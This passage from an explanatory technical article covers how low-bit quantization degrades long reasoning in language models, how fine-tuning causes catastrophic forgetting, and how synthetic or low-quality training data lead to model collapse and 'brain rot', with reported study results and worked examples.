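SpQR needs extra space to store its outliers, which counts against its lead. The loss also depended on model size. With GPTQ at 3 bits, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights kept 31% of its advantage, and the one with 14 billion kept 88%.

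Part of the explanation lies in how errors travel up the stack of blocks. If R is the error reaching a block, relative to the correct signal, Zhou and colleagues describe the error leaving it as roughly

G × R + Q,

where Q is the error that the block's own rounding adds and G is the factor by which the block enlarges or shrinks what it receives. Small differences in G add up. If each of 20 blocks adds one unit of error, the total is 20 when G is 1, but 57 when G is 1.1 and only 9 when it is 0.9. In the small Qwen3 models, the middle blocks kept enlarging the error. In the larger ones they mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly.

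Training seems to create some of this tolerance. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares trained models with randomly initialised ones whose weights lose about as much to rounding. Error builds up much less in the trained models because the new error from each block tends to oppose the error from earlier blocks. Removing this opposition sharply increases the final error.

### Why long reasoning suffers most

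Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often over thousands of tokens, and one error can spoil everything after it. If rounding the weights added a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the answer at each token, a response of 130 tokens would have an 88% chance of avoiding such an error, but a response of 3,200 tokens would have only a 4% chance. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real models can correct some of their errors.

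*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B quantized to 3 bits with AWQ. The model's average score fell by 27 points on six reasoning tests and by 3 points on three general tests. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, its score fell from 77% to 20%. The samples were small, with 30 questions for AIME and 100 for each of the other tests.

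Rounding does more harm at some text fragments than at others. In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated text by switching between a full-precision model and its 4-bit copy. Accuracy recovered much of the way when the full-precision model chose the fragments wherever it was confident, which was mostly at digits and operators. Accuracy recovered little when it chose only at uncertain points, where connecting phrases are common. Rounding rarely changed which digit scored highest, but it made the software, which picks partly at random, more likely to pick a different one. *ReSET* (2026) reports the same effect.

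### Whether longer traces cause the errors

Heavily quantized models also tend to write more. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models with several quantization methods. Across 28 pairs of model and method, larger drops in accuracy tended to come with larger increases in the length of the reasoning trace (rank correlation −0.73). In an extreme case, quantizing a model with 1.5 billion weights to 3 bits with AWQ reduced its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 85.6% to 47.0%. Its average trace grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

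Lotfi and colleagues used another language model to help sort this model's wrong answers. The model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 19 of its 72 errors at full precision, and in 139 of its 265 errors at 3 bits. The quantized model also made more use of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning.

A correlation can't show whether the extra writing does harm, so Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of 50 such words during generation. The 3-bit model's average accuracy over five tests rose from 29.0% to 35.2%, recovering about a third of the loss from its full-precision score of 48.5%. Making the words more likely lengthened traces by up to 445% and cut accuracy by up to 34%.

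*RATIO* (Bao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a word list and penalties fitted to each model. On the same 1.5-billion-weight model, again at 3 bits with AWQ, this halved the length of the traces and raised accuracy from 30.9% to 40.7%. Accuracy at full precision was 60.1%, so this method too recovered about a third of the loss.

That third is only a rough guide to how much harm the extra length does. In both experiments, traces were still almost twice as long as at full precision, so removing all the extra length might help more. But the penalty used by Lotfi and colleagues also improved the full-precision model by about two points, so some of the gain had nothing to do with quantization.

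Longer traces and lower accuracy don't always occur together. In tests by Lotfi and colleagues, an 8-billion-weight Llama model at 3 bits lost 14.5 points of accuracy while its traces grew by only 5%. Lian and colleagues saw the reverse in Qwen3-30B at 3 bits with GPTQ, where reasoning accuracy hardly changed but traces grew by 19%. Extra length therefore causes some of the errors in badly damaged models, but rounding can also cause errors without making traces much longer, and a longer trace can still end in a correct answer.

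Hard problems produce longer traces, so comparing long traces with short ones would overstate the harm. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, instead followed individual traces. Accuracy among unfinished traces fell with length, but only because the easy problems had already finished. Answers in the traces still running mostly improved. Between 3% and 4% of traces reached a correct answer early and then lost it, and loading the models at 4 or 8 bits didn't raise this rate. Zhou and colleagues did not test 3 bits, where Lotfi and colleagues saw the large increase.

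Lotfi and colleagues found that rounding changes a model's choices most at uncertain points and hardly at all at mathematical symbols. They measured where the probabilities change, while Lee and colleagues measured which changes spoil the answer, so the two results can differ without contradicting each other. For example, a stray "wait" often only delays the answer, but a wrong digit can ruin the calculation. The two groups also rounded differently, since Lee and colleagues quantized the activations and the cache as well as the weights.

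At 2 bits, reasoning traces often stop making progress. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92% to 17%. Many of its traces repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, some before reaching any answer and others after. On a set of graduate-level science questions, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the accuracy of the full-precision Qwen3-32B but left the 2-bit version's accuracy nearly unchanged.

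Software that detected the loops brought Qwen3-8B back to 74%. If the model had already given an answer, the software returned it. Otherwise, it reran the problem at full precision, so much of that 74% may come from the full-precision model's answers.

### Recovery by further training

Some of the loss at 3 bits can be avoided without retraining. Methods such as GPTQ use sample text to decide how to adjust the weights. When Lian and colleagues changed the sample text for Qwen3-4B from Wikipedia articles to worked mathematics, average accuracy rose from 28% to 65%, and traces shrank from 30,000 to 12,000 fragments. Training the model while simulating the rounding raised accuracy to 68%, compared with 73% at full precision.

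Training is essential below 3 bits per weight. The usual approach is distillation, in which the quantized model, the student, learns to match the next-fragment probabilities of a full-precision teacher on a fixed set of texts. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small Qwen3 models at 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight. The models regained 86% of their full-precision score on short multiple-choice questions, 56% on school word problems and 27% on MATH-500. They regained 16% on AMC23, a competition whose solutions run to about 3,200 fragments.

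The 86% figure overstates the recovery. Before any recovery training, the same models scored zero on every test that required them to write, but about 35% on the multiple-choice questions. Counting only performance above that floor, the recovery is about 60%, still more than twice the figure for MATH-500.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to training on the fixed texts. Rounding makes the student write something slightly different from those texts, and it has not learned to continue from its own altered output. So they had the student write its own solutions while the teacher supplied target probabilities at each step. An automatic checker also rewarded correct results. Across four models, average recovery on MATH-500 rose from 35% to 70%. In the smallest model at 2.79 bits, the share of solutions that ended in repetition fell from 70% to 17%.

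Some of this improvement is new learning rather than recovery, because the training included new mathematics problems. The smallest model also had a larger model as its teacher, and it scored slightly higher on the word problems than it had at full precision.

*Right on Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison, in which each student learned from its own full-precision original and earned no reward for correct answers. The table shows the paper's results for Qwen3-8B at 2 bits, alongside the best of three older training methods for each row.

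| Test | Full precision | Best training on fixed texts | Training on its own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| MATH-500 | 96% | 85% | 91% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 74% | 40% | 55% |
| AIME | 72% | 28% | 44% |
| Average of nine tests | 82% | 60% | 71% |

Training the model on its own outputs helped most on tests with long solutions, but those tests still had the most loss left. These results don't show whether rounding had suppressed the capability or erased it, because the teacher model supplies so much information about every fragment that training could have retaught an erased capability.

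At 4 bits the loss can disappear. Lee and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight model with its weights, activations and cache rounded to 4 bits, and it scored 65.9% on AIME. A full-precision model given the same amount of training, which is the fair comparison, scored 65.5%. The original model, without this training, scored 56.8%.

### What one average score hides

The 2-bit Qwen3-8B in the table keeps 86% of its performance on average, but 98% on school word problems and 61% on AIME. Adding more easy tests would raise the average without making the model better at hard ones. Someone choosing a compressed model for long derivations or difficult code needs scores on those tasks, for the exact file and quantization method they plan to use. If the compressed model scores close to the uncompressed one, they also need a paired test to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

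Accuracy also doesn't measure the extra time that longer traces take. Lian and colleagues recommend reporting the number of fragments alongside accuracy. In one of their tests, a 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the full-precision model took 285, even though the 4-bit model can produce each fragment faster. Alimaskina and colleagues estimate that 2-bit models with unstable traces ran at less than a quarter of full-precision speed when handling one request at a time. A test with a short length limit would miss much of this slowdown because it cuts off the loops early.

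## Forgetting caused by further training

Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on new data, can add one skill and damage others. Researchers call a sharp loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989, and it still affects large language models. It can happen even when the new data are sound and no one intends it. An operator who kept the original weights can restore them, but the model then loses the new skill.

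### How a new task overwrites an old one

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the current data. If an old task uses the same weights but no longer appears in the data, the loss doesn't measure any decline in performance on that task.

For example, a model with two weights, a and b, turns the inputs x₁ and x₂ into the output a·x₁ + b·x₂. The old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and the model has learned it with a = 1 and b = 1. The new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The loss on the new task is (a − 3)², so the gradient is 2(a − 3) for a and zero for b. If each step subtracts a quarter of the gradient, training goes as follows.

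| Step | a | b | New task (target 3) | Old task (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Limit | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new task alone never changes b, because every value of b works equally well for that task. How much the model forgets therefore depends on which of the many solutions training reaches.

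### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers from a fixed set, usually written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of the ones that earn a reward.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on the same prompts. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tested skills outside the training, such as common-sense reasoning, coding and, for the robot, opening and closing drawers. More aggressive training tends to improve the new skill more but also do more damage to others, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best results at each level of new-task performance.

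For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on earlier tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in earlier scores. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry produced the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights.

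Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one, the divergence for a prompt x is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) × log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The researchers averaged it over prompts from the new task. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and large if the fine-tuned model has nearly abandoned answers that the original favoured.

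The most thorough test of the idea used a small network that labels images of digits, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose the original network gives an even digit the label 2 with a probability of 45%, the label 4 with 45%, and an odd label with 10%. After fine-tuning, one network has probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% for the same labels, and another has 98%, 1% and 1%. Both are right 99% of the time, but the divergence from the original is 0.14 for the first and 1.59 for the second.

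The real network had also learned to recognise clothing, and fine-tuning it on digits alone made it forget some of that. The divergence on digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. An operator can track the divergence during fine-tuning without testing old skills.

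In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels for supervised fine-tuning that were always correct and kept the divergence as small as possible. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on suitable answers, which reinforcement learning happens to supply. If a model is right 20% of the time, the smallest change that makes it always right is to drop the wrong answers and multiply the probability of each right one by five. Reinforcement learning pushes towards this target because it reweights answers the model already gives. For the same reason, it has nothing to reinforce if the model never gives a right answer.

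*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tests, both in percentage points. A negative drop means scores improved on average.

| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
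|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

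Chen and colleagues credit training on the model's own current outputs, known as on-policy data. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the original model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote a new set at the start of each round of training, forgetting was mild or absent. Writing answers once per round takes less computation than generating them at every step, as reinforcement learning does.

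The divergence account doesn't easily explain why training on answers the model wrote in advance failed to prevent forgetting, because those answers come from the distribution that should require the least change. Repeated training on a fixed set may push the model past that distribution, since the measured divergence was far larger than with reinforcement learning. Higher divergence also didn't always mean more forgetting. After training on general knowledge, Llama 3.2 1B had a divergence of 39 and a drop of 35 points when it learned from its own earlier answers, compared with a divergence of 48 and a drop of 29 points when it learned from another model's answers. Across all the runs in this comparison, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of the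 mismatch may be noise.

Training on on-policy data doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its earlier abilities. In a simple simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from what it already did.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied how training on science questions changed the inside of a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model. They identified which attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention in each block) the model's answers depended on. About 68% of the original model's important heads were still important after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. But the model trained with reinforcement learning had the larger output divergence, so output divergence alone is an unreliable guide to what has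 changed inside a model.

This does not refute the rule found by Shenfeld and colleagues, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on old tasks instead of the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the higher figure may mean that reinforcement learning brought some heads back into use rather than leaving them undisturbed.

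### How much models lose in practice

An average score can hide forgetting. If a model loses ten correct answers and gains ten others, its average stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question on 12 public tests, for almost 30 combinations of model and training. It subtracts the losses expected from guessing. For example, with four choices per question and 70% accuracy before and after training, about 3% of questions should change from right to wrong by luck.

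The table shows the share of all questions that changed in each direction after this correction, and the share forgotten in two subjects.

| Model and type of training | Forgotten | Newly right | Forgotten, culture | Forgotten, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 32B, reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| s1.1 32B, a small set of reasoning examples | 3.9% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
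| QwQ-32B, large-scale reasoning training | 5.4% | 10.3% | 15.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, further training on code | 7.6% | 6.2% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, learning to follow instructions | 10.8% | 11.4% | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| OpenMath2 8B, mathematics | 28.8% | 4.2% | 49.9% | 17.1% |

Most of these losses were moderate, and several models gained more than they lost. The exception is OpenMath2, which lost more than half of its starting model's knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less. For instance, learning to follow instructions caused a loss of 8.5% in the Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights and 6.7% in the one with 32 billion.

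Culture was often the worst-affected subject, but the category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning erodes cultural knowledge in general. Some of the losses also occurred because models answered in the wrong format. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, or replied with a number when the question required a letter.

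Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, so they grouped the two together. That seems to contradict the experiments above, but the published models in their survey also differ in data, starting point and amount of training. INTELLECT-2, for example, forgot very little but also learned hardly anything. The controlled experiments are therefore better evidence of how the choice of method affects forgetting, though the survey tells us more about the losses in models that people use.

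### Forgotten skills that come back

Some forgetting is only suppression. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled only those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly returned as training continued, although no facts about group A reappeared in the data. A slow, lasting decline followed.

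The collapse comes from a shift that all the facts share. Suppose the model scores Paris 5, Lyon 3 and Rome 2 as answers to an old question. If fine-tuning on people from Italy raises the score of every Italian city by 4, the model answers Rome, but it still ranks Paris above Lyon, so the old fact is still there, hidden by the shift. The rescaling between layers makes this worse at first, because when the shared signal is large, rescaling shrinks the signal that identifies each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training reverses it.

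Subtracting the shift prevented the collapse in the small model. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts. Waiting is still not a reliable cure, because when the new answers resembled those of both groups, recall of both declined steadily and didn't recover. Even in the favourable case, Palit and colleagues found that small changes specific to each fact accumulated and caused the later decline.

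Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar split between quick suppression and slow erosion. They taught models an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in text they generated, but could still use them to predict what came next in text they were given. That ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one of them behaved similarly.

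The delay depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The time until a behaviour disappears is proportional to 1/(learning rate), but the time until the underlying representation fades is proportional to 1/(learning rate)². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the number of steps before the behaviour disappears and quadruples the number before the representation fades. Luo and colleagues attribute the fading to random noise in the updates, which slowly moves the weights away from their starting point.

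A failed test soon after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a skill is gone. A short retraining run, like the one used on the invoice sorter, would help determine whether it is. The skill is more likely to be gone after very long fine-tuning.

### Replay and penalties

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data. In the two-weight example, adding the old input back into the loss gives b a gradient, and training settles at a = 3 and b = −1, which solves both tasks.

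*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes replay in a model with 120 billion weights. The developer, Locai Labs, wanted to add Welsh and improve the model's use of command-line tools. Replay supplied 22% of the training examples, drawn from the original model's outputs and its earlier training data. Because the new examples were much longer, replay made up only about a tenth of the text. Accuracy on a short Welsh science test rose from 54% to 72%, and the score on school mathematics stayed at about 94%. Locai Labs didn't train a version without replay at this size, so the result doesn't show how much replay contributed.

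Drayson's trials on a model with 4 billion weights suggest that replay mainly protects the skills it covers. Fine-tuning without replayed model outputs lowered the instruction-following score from 88.7% to 86.1%. When the training data included replayed outputs from chat and instruction-following prompts, the score was 88.2%. The mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. Other training settings also differed between trials, so these differences may have more than one cause.

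Replay also takes time and needs suitable data. According to *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025), adding the original training data to fine-tuning raises its cost significantly. Many developers don't have that data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) avoids the need for it by having the model itself generate examples to replace the old ones.

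Another remedy is to penalise changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, does this by minimising

new-task loss + λ × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²,

where wᵢ⁰ is the original value of weight i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to the old tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This needs no old examples during fine-tuning, but it does need a copy of the original weights, an importance value for each and some old data to estimate those values.

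The penalty can also prevent learning. If λ and both importance values are 1 in the two-weight example, training stops at a = 2 and b = 1. The new task then gives 2 instead of 3, and the old task gives 3 instead of 2. The penalty treats each weight separately, so training misses the solution in which a change in b compensates for a change in a. The digit experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest the same weakness, since even importance-weighted changes accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting. Still, pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented the slow erosion that Luo and colleagues observed.

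### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn new things, so that it learns a new task less well than a newly initialized network does from the same data. This differs from forgetting, which lowers scores on old tasks.

In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed the effect in networks that learned long sequences of image-recognition tasks. The deep networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network. They prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

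One cause is units that stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for all the training data, its gradient is zero and its weights stop changing. Another cause, which Luo and colleagues also mention, is large weights. An update of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1%, but a weight of 10 by 0.01%.

The remedies for forgetting and for loss of plasticity can conflict. Weight decay helps preserve plasticity by shrinking all weights slightly at every step, which keeps them from growing too large. But in the grammar experiments, Luo and colleagues found that it made the representations of unused rules fade sooner. A penalty that holds weights near their old values protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. This conflict matters most for a system that keeps training for years. A developer who fine-tunes a fresh copy of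 the same original model each time avoids accumulating the damage.

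## Damage from bad training data

Fine-tuning can damage a model even when the new data are sound, and a model trained on bad data also learns their faults. The training set may contain output from earlier models, shallow social media posts, or documents that an attacker planted. An operator who still has a version of the model that predates the bad data can go back to it, but a developer who used such data from the start has to clean the data and train again.

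### Why rare cases disappear first

Model collapse is a decline over generations of models that each learn from the output of earlier ones. The models lose rare cases first because a limited sample can easily miss them.

Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly and writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. A topic that makes up one document in 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing. For a topic that makes up one in 100, the chance is about 0.004%. Once a topic is missing, the successor gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back.

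A bell curve, or Gaussian, shows how fast variety shrinks. Each generation draws n samples from the previous curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, x̄:

v = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Measured from the true mean, that average would be σ², the true variance. But x̄ comes from the samples themselves, so it lies closer to them than the true mean does. This lowers the result by σ²/n on average, which leaves (1 − 1/n)σ². The same factor applies in every generation, so after t generations

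expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ².

| Samples per generation | Expected variance left after 100 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.95% |

The mean also drifts, because each sample mean differs slightly from the mean of the distribution being sampled. With 100 samples per generation, the mean after 100 generations is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

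Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1 when the sample size is fixed. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in almost every run, while a few runs with huge variances keep the average up. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, reaches the same result and adds that collapse can be avoided if the data grow fast enough or if each generation keeps the old data.

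### The dispute over model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next generation on those continuations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance declined only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

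Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new data are usually added to old data instead of replacing them. They trained successive small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, the loss on the original kind of story rose from generation to generation. When the new stories were added to the training set, the loss stayed level or fell.

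Their analysis of simple linear models explains the difference. If each model trains only on the newest output, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. If all the data accumulate, the newest batch in generation i is 1/i of the total, so it shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. In an intermediate case, each model trains only on the newest output, but the amount of that output keeps growing, and generation i adds 1/i as much squared error. In the table, the squared error from the first generation is set to 1.

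| Data for the next model | Total error after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest output only, fixed amount | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Newest output only, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| All earlier data plus the newest output | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generates faces. The model's error still rose, though slowly, and its pictures kept major differences between faces, such as gender, but lost details such as glasses.

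Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, then argued that even 1% of synthetic data, meaning data from another model, can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. For a linear model with d weights and n training examples, they derive a test error of roughly

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where σ² is the noise in the answers, p is the synthetic share of the data and c² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the real ones. More data shrink the first term but not the second. If σ² and c² are both 1 and the model has 100 weights, a synthetic share of 10% leaves a floor of 0.01, and the first term falls to that level at 10,000 examples. A share of 1% leaves a floor of 0.0001, which starts to matter at around a million examples. A tiny share of poor synthetic data does stop progress eventually, but only once the error is already very low.

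The two results are compatible because they rest on different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling. A model whose error settles at a low floor has collapsed only by the second definition. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) counted eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers.

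Schaeffer, who also helped lead the accumulation experiments, and his colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions. Developers don't delete existing data after training a model, and real training sets are so large that total collapse would take an enormous number of generations. They expect average performance to hold up as real and synthetic data accumulate, but they expect models to lose some rare material. They leave open how much will be lost and how quickly.

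### What decides the outcome

Accumulating data helps only under certain conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, given standard statistical assumptions and a large enough sample in each generation. The paper also constructs artificial cases where those statistical assumptions don't hold and collapse comes arbitrarily fast, even though all the data accumulate.

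Bias in the synthetic data increases the damage. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's weights. The sample has to grow with each generation to limit how far the weights drift, and it has to grow faster if each fit is biased. Text generation often introduces such a bias by favouring probable fragments of text. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues made their models favour probable fragments more strongly, replacing the data raised the loss faster.

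The effect of synthetic text also depends on how it is made. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on textbooks that a model wrote from keywords gave much worse results. For models with a billion weights, a mixture with two-thirds textbooks was still worse than web text, but a mixture with one-third became better than web text after about 20 billion tokens (text fragments). Rephrasing probably does less harm because it keeps much of the variety of the original pages. The study covers only one round of training on synthetic text, so it can't show whether the benefit would last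 over several generations of models.

Measuring variance alone can miss practical damage. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), each new image generator was trained only on its predecessors' pictures. Early generators produced new images, but after several generations, later ones only copied their training data. The pictures had formed many tight clusters, although their overall spread had changed little. Training each generation on a more varied subset of pictures slowed the shift towards copying.

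*FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models under conditions between replacement and accumulation. At each of six stages, the researchers added new human text, but the latest model also rewrote all the older text. The human-written share of the data fell from 100% to about 17%. Collapse did not appear reliably in fewer than six stages. The researchers delayed it by changing the training loss to ignore any fragment of text that the model already predicted with high confidence, since such fragments are more common in a model's own writing. With this change, models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they declined.

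Collapse is therefore most likely in a closed loop with small samples, little variety and no access to the original data. A developer who keeps a large archive of human text and adds varied synthetic text is more likely to see a gradual loss of rare cases than collapse.

### Low-quality text from social media

Training on human writing can also damage a model. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four language models on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk as posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Both sets contained about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers then gave every model the same short training in following instructions.

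The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The original model also received the instruction training. Higher scores are better except in the last row.

| Test | Original model | Control posts only | Half junk | Junk only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts, overall | 93.9 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
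| Finding the most common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 61.8 | 52.3 |
| Tracking variables through a long text | 98.3 | 86.3 | 59.4 | 22.4 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

The control posts also lowered the science score by five points, so the effect of the junk is the further drop of 15 points. Llama 3 had originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 12 million times as many as either set contained. The damage therefore resembles the forgetting that fine-tuning causes, and the experiment doesn't show what the same posts would do as a small part of a full training set.

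Length explains only part of the result. In the experiments by Xing and colleagues, junk posts selected by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points compared with the control, while those selected by length alone lowered it by 10.0 points. Length mattered more for the long-text tests, which is unsurprising after training on very short posts.

Another definition of junk was based on content, with a separate language model sorting sensational or superficial posts from better ones. Training on this junk lowered the science score by 8.9 points compared with the control, and replacing a fifth of it with better posts removed the loss.

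Much of the decline came from skipped reasoning. On the science test, 84% of the junk-trained model's wrong answers included no working. The model may still have had the ability to reason but had learned to write briefly. When a stronger model criticised its answers over several rounds, the damaged model skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. But the stronger model also supplied facts and logic, so this doesn't show how much ability remained. When the damaged model criticised its own answers, it made more errors.

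Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the model with up to 50,000 general instruction examples, or with up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text followed by instruction training. The instruction examples helped more. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original in science and 9 points below it on long texts, and their risk score was 17.4 points higher. The repair reversed about an eighth of the science loss shown in the table, three-fifths of the long-text loss and a third of the increase in risk.

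This does not establish that the capability was erased. There was only about twice as much clean web text as junk, and none of the repair data targeted the skills that had declined. A short retraining run on science questions with fully worked solutions would be a better test.

### Planted documents

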